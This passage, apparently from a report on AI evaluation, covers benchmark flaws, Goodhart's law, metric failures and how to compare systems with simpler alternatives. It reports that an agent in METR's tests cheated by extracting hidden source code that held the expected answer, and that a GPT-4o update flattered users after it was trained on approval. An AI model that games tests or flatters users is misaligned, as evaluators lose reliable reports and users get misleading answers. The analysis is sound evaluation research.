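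OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. No one reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so some of them may also be broken.

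If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may be undeserved, because one of the faults, which the engineers found in 9.4% of all the tasks, is a test that checks too little to catch an incomplete solution. A flawed benchmark can therefore overstate a model's ability as well as understate it.

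### When work passes the tests but people would reject it

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with human judgement. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of these, so some rejections must reflect differences of opinion or the unusual conditions of the study. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%.

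After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would have been rejected. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, while others broke something else or did not fix the fault. An earlier METR comparison of test results with human review covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. Its tasks were also much harder, with the average human solution changing over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

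METR does not conclude that AI systems can't satisfy maintainers. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after feedback, and the newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. But the result shows that an organisation can't take a 60% test score to mean that 60% of the work is ready to use.

METR's findings seem to conflict on one point with OpenAI's audit, which found many tests that could reject correct solutions. When METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. With so few problems, METR could have missed many valid changes. The two groups also used different standards. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that might reject a working solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular change was good enough to accept. A change that fails an unfair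 test may also have real faults, so maintainers could still reject it.

### Scoring an agent that cheats

Evaluators also have to decide what to do when an agent gets the right result by cheating. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

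| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The estimates differ so much partly because they depend on a few very long tasks. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data at all for several of these. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

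An organisation that wants to know what an agent can do for it should normally count cheating as failure. If an agent at the benefits office closed a case by changing the record instead of answering the claimant, the office would gain nothing. But a security team assessing the harm the agent might do to its network would need to know that the agent could change the record.

### Comparing the work with a professional's

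Two benchmarks are meant to measure useful work more closely by comparing an AI system's output with a professional's work on the same task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled AI and human work. They rated the output of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

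This kind of grading takes a lot of expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI made nine comparisons for each task, or 1,980 for each model, and a comparison took over an hour on average. They also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time. That is nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%), but the developers do not consider the grader a full substitute. It could, for example, favour one model's style without this showing in the overall agreement rate. The human grading was not perfectly blind either, because experts may have recognised some models by their habits, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

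The GDPval tasks come with complete instructions and allow a single attempt, while in ordinary work much of the effort can go into finding out what a client wants. When the researchers gave a model less context, it performed worse. Scores also depend on how people use the model. Telling GPT-5 to check its documents carefully raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

The company Artificial Analysis scores newer models on its own version, GDPval-AA. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) reports an Elo score of 1861 for Claude Opus 5, over 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. A model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of comparisons with the other model. The Elo score can't be compared with the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, because that figure measured success against people.

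The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of them from freelancers, who supplied their finished work and the client's instructions and files. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects for which human graders consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

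The best automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives the top rate as 16.1%. The difference may be due to which projects were counted, since 15.8% matches 38 of all 240 projects and 16.1% matches 37 of the 230 that the researchers keep private. With so few projects, the margin of error for the top score is about 5 percentage points, and the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

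The rise since 2025 comes from both better models and the stronger setup the Center gave them, in which a second agent criticised the work and the first revised it. Each project had a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. An organisation that only typed the client's instructions into a chat window would probably get worse results.

The index also leaves out work that requires talking with a client, physical labour or a long wait for results, and its main score gives no credit for a nearly finished project. The Center found that a model's success rate was no lower on projects that take people longer, so METR's time horizons do not fit this kind of work. Models cannot yet do some tasks that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some tasks that take a person hours.

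GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both appeared in October 2025, but the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the index. Both counted a tie with the professional as a success, so the gap seems to come mostly from differences in the tasks. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations with detailed instructions, while many projects in the index need specialised design or video software. Neither set of tasks resembles answering a claimant's question about moving in with a partner, so the office would learn more about its chatbot by having its own officers grade its answers to a few hundred real questions.

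## What happens to a proxy once a system is optimised for it?

Suppose the benefits office finds that when claimants click "this helped" under a chatbot answer, officers usually grade that answer as good too. Clicks then seem to be a convenient proxy for helpfulness, but the office has only tested them on answers from a chatbot that was not trained to win clicks. If training starts to reward clicks, the chatbot will write different answers, and a click may no longer indicate a good one.

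The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) notes that her version is now the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

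When a system is optimised for a proxy, the proxy may lose only a little of its value, or it may lead to real harm, depending on why it differs from the goal. Strathern's wording does not allow for this variation and, taken literally, would rule out every target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate at once.

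### Why the best score disappoints

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy contains error. An option with a very high score probably has both a high true value and an error in its favour, so its true value tends to be lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

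Let *V* be the true value of an option and let the proxy be *M* = *V* + error, where *V* and the error are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The expected value of *V* then rises in a straight line with *M*. The slope of that line is the covariance of *V* and *M* divided by the variance of *M*. Since the error is independent of *V*, the covariance is just var(*V*), and the variance of *M* is var(*V*) + var(error). Therefore

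E[*V* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × var(*V*)/(var(*V*) + var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average.

The same arithmetic applies when the office chooses a model. Suppose suppliers offer it many models, which would find an average of 350 overpayments a month, with a standard deviation of 15 between models. Chance adds a standard deviation of about 15 to the result of a one-month test. A model that finds 380 in its test is 30 above the average, so the office should expect it to find only about 365 a month in use.

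Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact proxy can avoid this effect. It still seems the easiest of the four to deal with, as *Embedded Agency* suggests, because anyone who knows the variances can calculate how far to mark down a score. If every score has the same error variance, the option with the highest score still has the highest expected value, so marking the scores down doesn't change the choice. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. If var(*V*) is 1, a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 is worth 1 on average, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.5 is worth 2.

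The loss can be much worse when very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a data fault gives the highest possible risk score to 20 random claims. On a list of 1,000, they take up only 2% of the places and do little harm. But if staff could check only 20 claims, the faulty scores would fill the whole list. Since 5% of all claims are overpaid, staff would find about one overpayment, no more than if they had picked 20 claims at random.

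In one setting that El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse mathematically, true values have an upper limit and the proxy's errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors far more common than they would be under a normal distribution. As a smaller and smaller share of top-scoring options is chosen, their average true value first rises, then falls back to its level with no selection, because extreme scores nearly always result from extreme errors.

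As long as the proxy's error is independent of the true value, choosing options that score above a cutoff can't do worse on average than choosing at random. Without that independence, the harm has no limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the most erratic scores, so raising the cutoff selects worse and worse options. But if true values vary more wildly than errors do, the highest scores are the most trustworthy.

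A high correlation between proxy and goal is therefore weak evidence that the top-scoring option is good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what it has already shown them. The proxy greatly underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the program, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best proxy score scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best available setting. They describe the simulation as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about real systems. Still, the result gives organisations a reason to examine the highest scores one by one before acting on them.

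### Extremes, causes and opponents

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. A formula that predicts damage from measured wind speed could be accurate on ordinary days and badly wrong in a hurricane. The office might find that chatbot answers with two links to forms help claimants more than answers with none. If it then rewarded links in training, the chatbot could start giving answers with 30. *Embedded Agency* warns that mild optimisation may not reveal the problem, because the proxy works well until the system reaches unfamiliar conditions.

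Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but rewarding length will then produce longer answers that aren't more informative. A teacher who simply changes pupils' grades also raises the proxy without the pupils learning more. This can happen even when the proxy was understood correctly at the start. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a planner puts many windmills where the wind is strong, and the windmills slow the wind enough to make the original measurements useless.

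Adversarial Goodhart involves other people or systems with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which may not be true, in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill. In this story the reward gave people the motive, but people may also exploit a measure for reasons they already had. If dishonest claimants learned that the office's model flags incomes in round numbers, they would stop reporting round numbers. The social scientist Donald Campbell described this kind of pressure when he wrote that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

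An AI system can also actively manipulate a proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the language models in its experiments too weak to do this, and advised caution in applying its results to stronger ones. METR's 2026 tests, in which an agent extracted an expected answer from hidden source code, suggest that this caution was justified.

The remedy depends on the mechanism. Testing a model on more claims reduces regressional losses, but does nothing to stop a claimant who knows what the model looks for from tailoring a claim to it.

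### When the numbers improved and the service got worse

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2012 paper by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a fault in the Bing search engine that improved two of the company's most important metrics. The fault occurred in an experiment that showed a different version of Bing to randomly chosen users, who got very poor search results. Queries per person rose by more than 10%, and revenue per person by more than 30%. People who couldn't find an answer had to search again, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked relevant beside such bad results.

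Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all web searches, so queries had seemed a natural thing to count. Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

Queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show whether a change attracts new users. If search improves, sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Queries per session should usually fall, because people can stop searching once they find what they want, though they may also stop because they have given up. A fault that raised queries per session by 15% and cut sessions per user by 4% would raise total queries by about 10% (1.15 × 0.96 = 1.104), so the lost visits would not be visible in the total.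 Kohavi and colleagues therefore treat sessions per user as the key metric to increase.

Nobody at Bing was trying to exploit the numbers, but an automated process that selected the version that earned the most revenue would have kept the fault. Kohavi and colleagues expect that bad results would eventually drive users to competitors, though their figures for this experiment cover only the short term.

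Social media companies deliberately optimise for engagement. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten posts this system chose for each of 806 users with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which list they came from.

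The posts the system chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Users felt worse about their opponents after reading these posts. When asked whether they wanted to see such posts, users rated the system's choices slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political choices lower (by 0.18). Engagement was thus a tolerable proxy for what users said they wanted in general but a poor one for political posts, a difference that an average over all posts would not have shown.

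Milli and colleagues also tried a different proxy, picking the ten posts that each user most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that the user had rated. The new list contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it had fewer posts from the user's opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Using hostility to break ties between equally popular posts reduced it without this loss of opponents' posts.

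The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats, and the study measured reactions to single posts, not lasting changes in opinion. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram that Milli and colleagues cite found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation. On the other hand, ranking can change what people write, and comparing two lists from the same day cannot show this.

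A chatbot trained on users' approval can go wrong in a similar way. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began to withdraw the update within days.

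According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward for answers to which users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. As a hypothetical example, suppose an honest answer earns 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for approval, and a flattering one earns 0.7 and 0.8. If approval is given a weight of 0.2 and added to quality, the honest answer scores higher, by 1.04 to 0.86. If the weight rises to 0.8, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.34 to 1.16, although the honest one still earns more for quality.

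The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the measured results. Its trials with users counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so part of the evidence for releasing the model was the same quantity that training had rewarded. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

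OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics are good. The second promise will be hard to keep when the only objection is a tester's impression. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of its own mistake, and it does not include figures for how much flattery increased or how much each change contributed.

### Counting activity in place of results

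Organisations that buy AI tools for their staff often measure how much work the staff produce. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for review, and merging it makes the changes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the company covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

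| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company had roughly doubled its number. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI accounts for an increase of about 46% per developer, with the rest of the doubling due to a company-wide rise. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

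He and colleagues found little sign that developers simply gamed the target. People can inflate a count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the pull requests got larger. Output barely changed when the order went out, and rose as each developer began to use AI. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The evidence on size is weaker than it looks, however, because an AI tool can produce extra lines with almost no effort. The researchers acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

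The target also did not measure changes in code review. The average reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and reviewers approved more of them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that share might not reflect faults that take longer to appear, or code that is hard to maintain.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages, from writing code to releasing software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published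 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions that people can install). A manager could report any of these figures as the gain from AI.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Writing code faster adds little to final output if those stages can't keep up. The researchers also found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four large app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, where the results could differ.

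No one had told these GitHub developers to make more commits, so the result doesn't depend on them gaming the metric. AI made commits easier to produce, and developers now make about 2.2 times as many per release as before (2.8/1.3). A firm that still used the old ratio to estimate releases from commits would get more than twice the true number.

Some firms now require employees to use AI. He and colleagues mention that Shopify, which makes software for online shops, calls effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of its employees, and that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. These examples show employers enforcing adoption, but not rating staff by how much AI they use. Such a rating would reward spending, because staff can increase their use of a tool whenever they like. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one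 AI tool, Claude Code, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

### Remedies and their limits

An organisation can use its past experiments to choose a better proxy. Analysts compare how each experiment changed the candidate proxies with how it changed the long-term outcome, and prefer the proxy whose changes best predict changes in the outcome. This differs from checking whether people with high proxy scores also have good outcomes. For example, a change that makes everyone search more on Bing won't necessarily make them loyal, even though Bing's most frequent searchers may well be its most loyal users.

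Analysts usually estimate a change's effects on the proxy and the outcome from the same people. If one group happens to contain keener users, both measures will look better in that group, even if the change did nothing. The covariance observed across experiments is the covariance of the true effects plus that of the sampling errors, so analysts have to estimate the second term and subtract it. They also need many experiments that lasted long enough to record the outcome. Microsoft had run thousands of experiments by 2012, but a benefits office may have run none. Even a long record provides little evidence about the effects of a change much larger than any in it.

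The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures to predict an outcome that takes years to arrive. Analysts use old records to estimate the average long-term outcome for each combination of short-term results. They then run a short experiment, predict each participant's long-term outcome, and compare the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

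Suppose the benefits office wants to know how much money it will eventually get back. In its old records, overpayments that claimants accepted brought in €300 on average, and those they disputed brought in €120. After a month, the office knows which findings claimants have disputed.

| | Expected repayment each | Model's list | Present list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted findings | €300 | 210 | 240 |
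| Disputed findings | €120 | 140 | 60 |
| Total findings | | 350 | 300 |
| Predicted repayment | | €79,800 | €79,200 |

On these figures, the 50 extra overpayments would bring in only €600 more, because claimants dispute so many of the model's findings. The office would learn this in a month instead of years.

The prediction is right only if the system affects the long-term outcome entirely through the short-term measures, and if the old relationship between them still holds. If checks frightened eligible people into giving up their claims, the index would miss the harm because the table doesn't record it. If the model found a new type of overpayment that people can rarely repay, the old averages would be too high. The index is also a proxy, so optimising it for a long time makes such failures more likely.

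Another approach is to keep one measure out of the optimisation. For example, the office could train its chatbot on clicks and have officers grade a random sample of answers that the office never uses for training. Suppose two measures of the same option have independent errors, each with the same variance as the true value. If the office chooses an option because it scores 4 on the first measure, the formula above gives an expected true value of 2. The option's expected score on the second measure is also 2, because the office didn't use that measure to choose it.

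This works only while the measure is not used to make decisions. If the office discards ten versions of the chatbot because officers gave them low grades, it is optimising for the officers' grades, and the winning version's grade will be too high. The two measures can also share an error. For example, officers who like a confident tone as much as claimants do will not notice when the chatbot is confidently wrong. Similarly, guardrail metrics can only detect harms that someone thought to measure.

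A long-running control group removes the need to choose the right short-term measure. The organisation keeps a small, randomly chosen group on the old system for months or years and compares outcomes directly. The office could reserve 50 of its 1,000 monthly checks for claims chosen by the present method from a random 5% of claims. Over a year, those 600 checks would find about 180 overpayments, compared with 210 if the model had chosen them. The standard error of that difference is about 11 or 12, so the office would need most of a year to be fairly sure that the model was still better. It would miss about 30 overpayments over the year by running the comparison.

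Measuring rarer outcomes, such as people wrongly losing their benefits, would require a larger group or more time. The control group can also stop being a fair comparison. On Twitter, ranking influences what people write and whom they follow, so it changes even what users with a chronological feed see.

### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) starts from the position that metrics are useful for measuring systems and motivating people, even though some distortion is unavoidable. An organisation that rejects every flawed proxy still has to make decisions, and the officer's hunches it would rely on instead also contain errors. If a proxy's errors are normally distributed, independent of the true value and equal to it in variance, the selected options are on average half as far above the mean as their proxy scores, and stricter selection still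 finds better options. The benefits office's records contain mistakes, but those mistakes are tolerable if the model finds close to 350 overpayments where random checks would find 50.

Better evidence also takes time. If the office waited two years for final repayment figures before adopting the model, and the model proved as good as it was in its test, the office would have missed 1,200 overpayments (50 a month for 24 months). Waiting makes more sense when a mistake would be hard to reverse, for instance if people could lose their homes before the office noticed that the proxy had failed.

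A proxy also tends to become less reliable the more a system is optimised for it. Choosing the top 10% of claims involves much less optimisation than training a chatbot to raise its reward over a huge number of attempts. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found this effect in a wide range of simulated settings where systems learn from rewards. A proxy that is good enough for choosing between two finished chatbots may therefore not be good enough for training one.

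An organisation can also deliberately optimise less. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) mentions a proposal called quantilisers, which choose randomly among good options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the earlier example of 20 claims with faulty scores, an office that could make only 20 checks would find about one overpayment by checking the top 20 claims, but about seven by checking 20 drawn at random from the top 1,000. If no scores were faulty, though, the random draw would probably find fewer overpayments than checking the top 20.

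The same proxy can be good enough for one use and harmful in another. The office can reasonably rank claims by the chance that an officer will record an overpayment, but it should not pay officers a bonus for each overpayment they record. Some officers would record doubtful cases, claimants would spend months appealing, and the office would train the next model on those records.

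## With which alternatives should the system be compared?

The benefits office has so far judged its model mainly against its current method of choosing claims, which finds 300 overpayments compared with the model's 350. That comparison helps the office decide whether to switch to the model. It needs other comparisons to learn whether a cheap rule would do as well, or whether the money would achieve more elsewhere.

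| Comparator | Question it answers | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Is the activity worth doing at all? | Pay every claim without a check |
| Present practice | Would a change improve matters? | Officers choose 1,000 claims as they do now |
| Simple rule | Does the system's complexity earn its cost? | Check claims where income changed recently |
| Another model | Is this the best system of its kind? | The model trained on the amount overpaid |
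| Same money without AI | Is this the best use of the money? | More checks, chosen in the present way |

### What the same money would buy

Suppose that a check costs €100 in officers' time and that an average overpayment is €400. The 50 extra overpayments the model finds each month are worth €20,000. When the office set its thresholds, it assumed that the model would cost €8,000 a month, the value of 20 average overpayments. Suppose the full cost, including the staff who maintain the data feed, turns out to be €15,000. The model must then find 338 overpayments a month to pay for itself, so a model that only just passed the old threshold of 330 would lose money.

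The same €15,000 would pay for 150 more checks, which would find 45 overpayments at today's 30% success rate. But officers presumably check the most suspicious claims first, so further checks will probably succeed less often. If the success rate fell to 20%, they would find 30 overpayments.

| Option | Checks | Overpayments found | Money found | Cost of checks and system | Money found less cost |
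|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Present practice | 1,000 | 300 | €120,000 | €100,000 | €20,000 |
| Present practice and 150 more checks, at 30% | 1,150 | 345 | €138,000 | €115,000 | €23,000 |
| Present practice and 150 more checks, at 20% | 1,150 | 330 | €132,000 | €115,000 | €17,000 |
| Model | 1,000 | 350 | €140,000 | €115,000 | €25,000 |
| Model trained on the amount overpaid | 1,000 | 250 | €225,000 | €115,000 | €110,000 |

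The model only narrowly beats the extra checks. If a check cost €90 instead of €100, the office could buy about 167, and at a 30% success rate these would find as many extra overpayments as the model. The extra checks would also affect more people who were not overpaid. If 1,150 checks find 345 overpayments, 805 people are checked who were not overpaid, compared with 650 under the model.

A simple rule could change this conclusion more easily. A rule that cost €1,000 a month to maintain would only have to find more than 315 overpayments to leave the office better off than the model does. The office should therefore test one or two rules on the same claims before it signs a contract. The last row of the table shows that the office's choice of target matters far more than the 50 extra overpayments.

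Taking no action is the hardest alternative to measure. The table gives it a value of zero, but if claimants learned that nobody was checking, some might stop reporting changes in their income, and overpayments would soon exceed 500 a month. The table also counts money found, some of which may not be repaid. If claimants disputed the model's findings as often as in the earlier example of predicted repayments, the 50 extra overpayments it found would bring in only €600, and the office would lose more than €14,000 a month by using the model.

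The arithmetic for these comparisons is quick, but it is harder to get a believable success rate for checks the office has never made. The office could start by making 50 of them.

### When a simple method did as well

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared it with human guesses and a simple formula, using records from Broward County, Florida. People recruited online read a few facts about each defendant and guessed whether that person would be arrested again within two years. On 1,000 defendants, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, the average participant 62%, and the majority vote of a group of 20 participants 67%. The formula also reached about 67% using only age and the number of previous convictions, while COMPAS can use up to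 137 facts about a defendant.

Critics focused on the human side of the comparison. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), Holsinger and colleagues pointed out that COMPAS did better than the average individual participant, and that courts rely on one judge rather than a vote of 20 people. Participants also learned after every guess whether they were right, which judges seldom do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got similar results, but the algorithms did better than people when the people received no feedback, or when both had more information about each defendant.

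The finding about the simple formula has held up better. Angelino and colleagues had already matched COMPAS's accuracy in 2017 with a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences. However, both results rest on a flawed data file. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the file contained too many reoffenders, and that the true rate of reoffending was about 36%, not 45%. At that rate, COMPAS would be right about 66% of the time, and a rule that predicts nobody will reoffend would be right 64% of the time. Such a rule is useless to a judge because it never identifies a reoffender, which is also why accuracy is a poor measure when most cases are negative. But a reader who sees "65% accurate" should know that a rule this simple scores about the same.

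A larger test, the Fragile Families Challenge, followed in 2020. In it, 160 teams tried to predict how 15-year-olds and their families were faring, using nearly 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues scored the predictions by *R*², which is 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average and 1 for perfect ones. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for four other outcomes, such as eviction. With an *R*² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average (1 − √0.8). The winning entries were only slightly better than a regression with four variables that an expert had chosen.

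The data covered only 4,242 families, which gave complex methods little to learn from. Savcisens and colleagues later trained a model on detailed records of about six million people in Denmark, and it predicted early deaths better than simpler methods did. But Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households and concluded in 2024 that many life outcomes will stay hard to predict even with large datasets, because events that no survey recorded had changed people's lives. Nobody can know beforehand which case a new project resembles, so the test has to include the simple method.

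Wisconsin's school dropout warning system scored individual pupils on their risk of dropping out. The state's education department maintained that these predictions "can lead to critical interventions", according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores ranked pupils accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data were also consistent with no effect. They also found that at-risk pupils were so concentrated in certain schools and districts that the state could have targeted help just as efficiently without individual scores, by choosing places with poor graduation rates.

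Researchers have since studied when this happens. In the mathematical model of *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024), predictions about individuals beat averages for schools or neighbourhoods only when those places don't differ much and the budget is large. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) compares the gain from better predictions with the gain from helping more people. The benefits office can make a crude version of this comparison. It pays €300 for each extra overpayment it finds through the model (€15,000/50), compared with €333 or €500 through extra checks, depending on their success rate.

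*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) applies the idea to long-term unemployment in Germany. Better prediction helps most when an agency can predict almost nothing or already predicts almost perfectly. In between, where many real systems lie, an agency often gains more by expanding its capacity to help people. This result depends on what each improvement costs. A small gain in accuracy may take an analyst only a few weeks, while more capacity means paying more caseworkers every month.

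### A fair comparison with people

Amsterdam compared an algorithm with its own caseworkers before deciding whether to adopt it, and dropped it because of the results. The city had developed Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, hoping to investigate fewer people and to be right about more of them. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, and its developers adjusted it when tests showed bias against applicants with a migration background. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that when the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, it flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. It also showed a new bias against women and Dutch nationals.

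Amsterdam's earlier tests on old records had looked encouraging. If the city had compared the adjusted model only with the unadjusted one, it would have seen an improvement and might have gone ahead.

Comparisons with people can go wrong in several ways, most of which the benefits office can avoid by planning. Officers and the model should choose from the same 10,000 claims, because one month may contain more obvious cases than another. They should also choose the same number of claims. If officers picked 600 and the model picked 1,000, the model could find more overpayments merely by flagging more people, so the fair comparison would be between the officers' 600 claims and the top 600 in the model's ranking.

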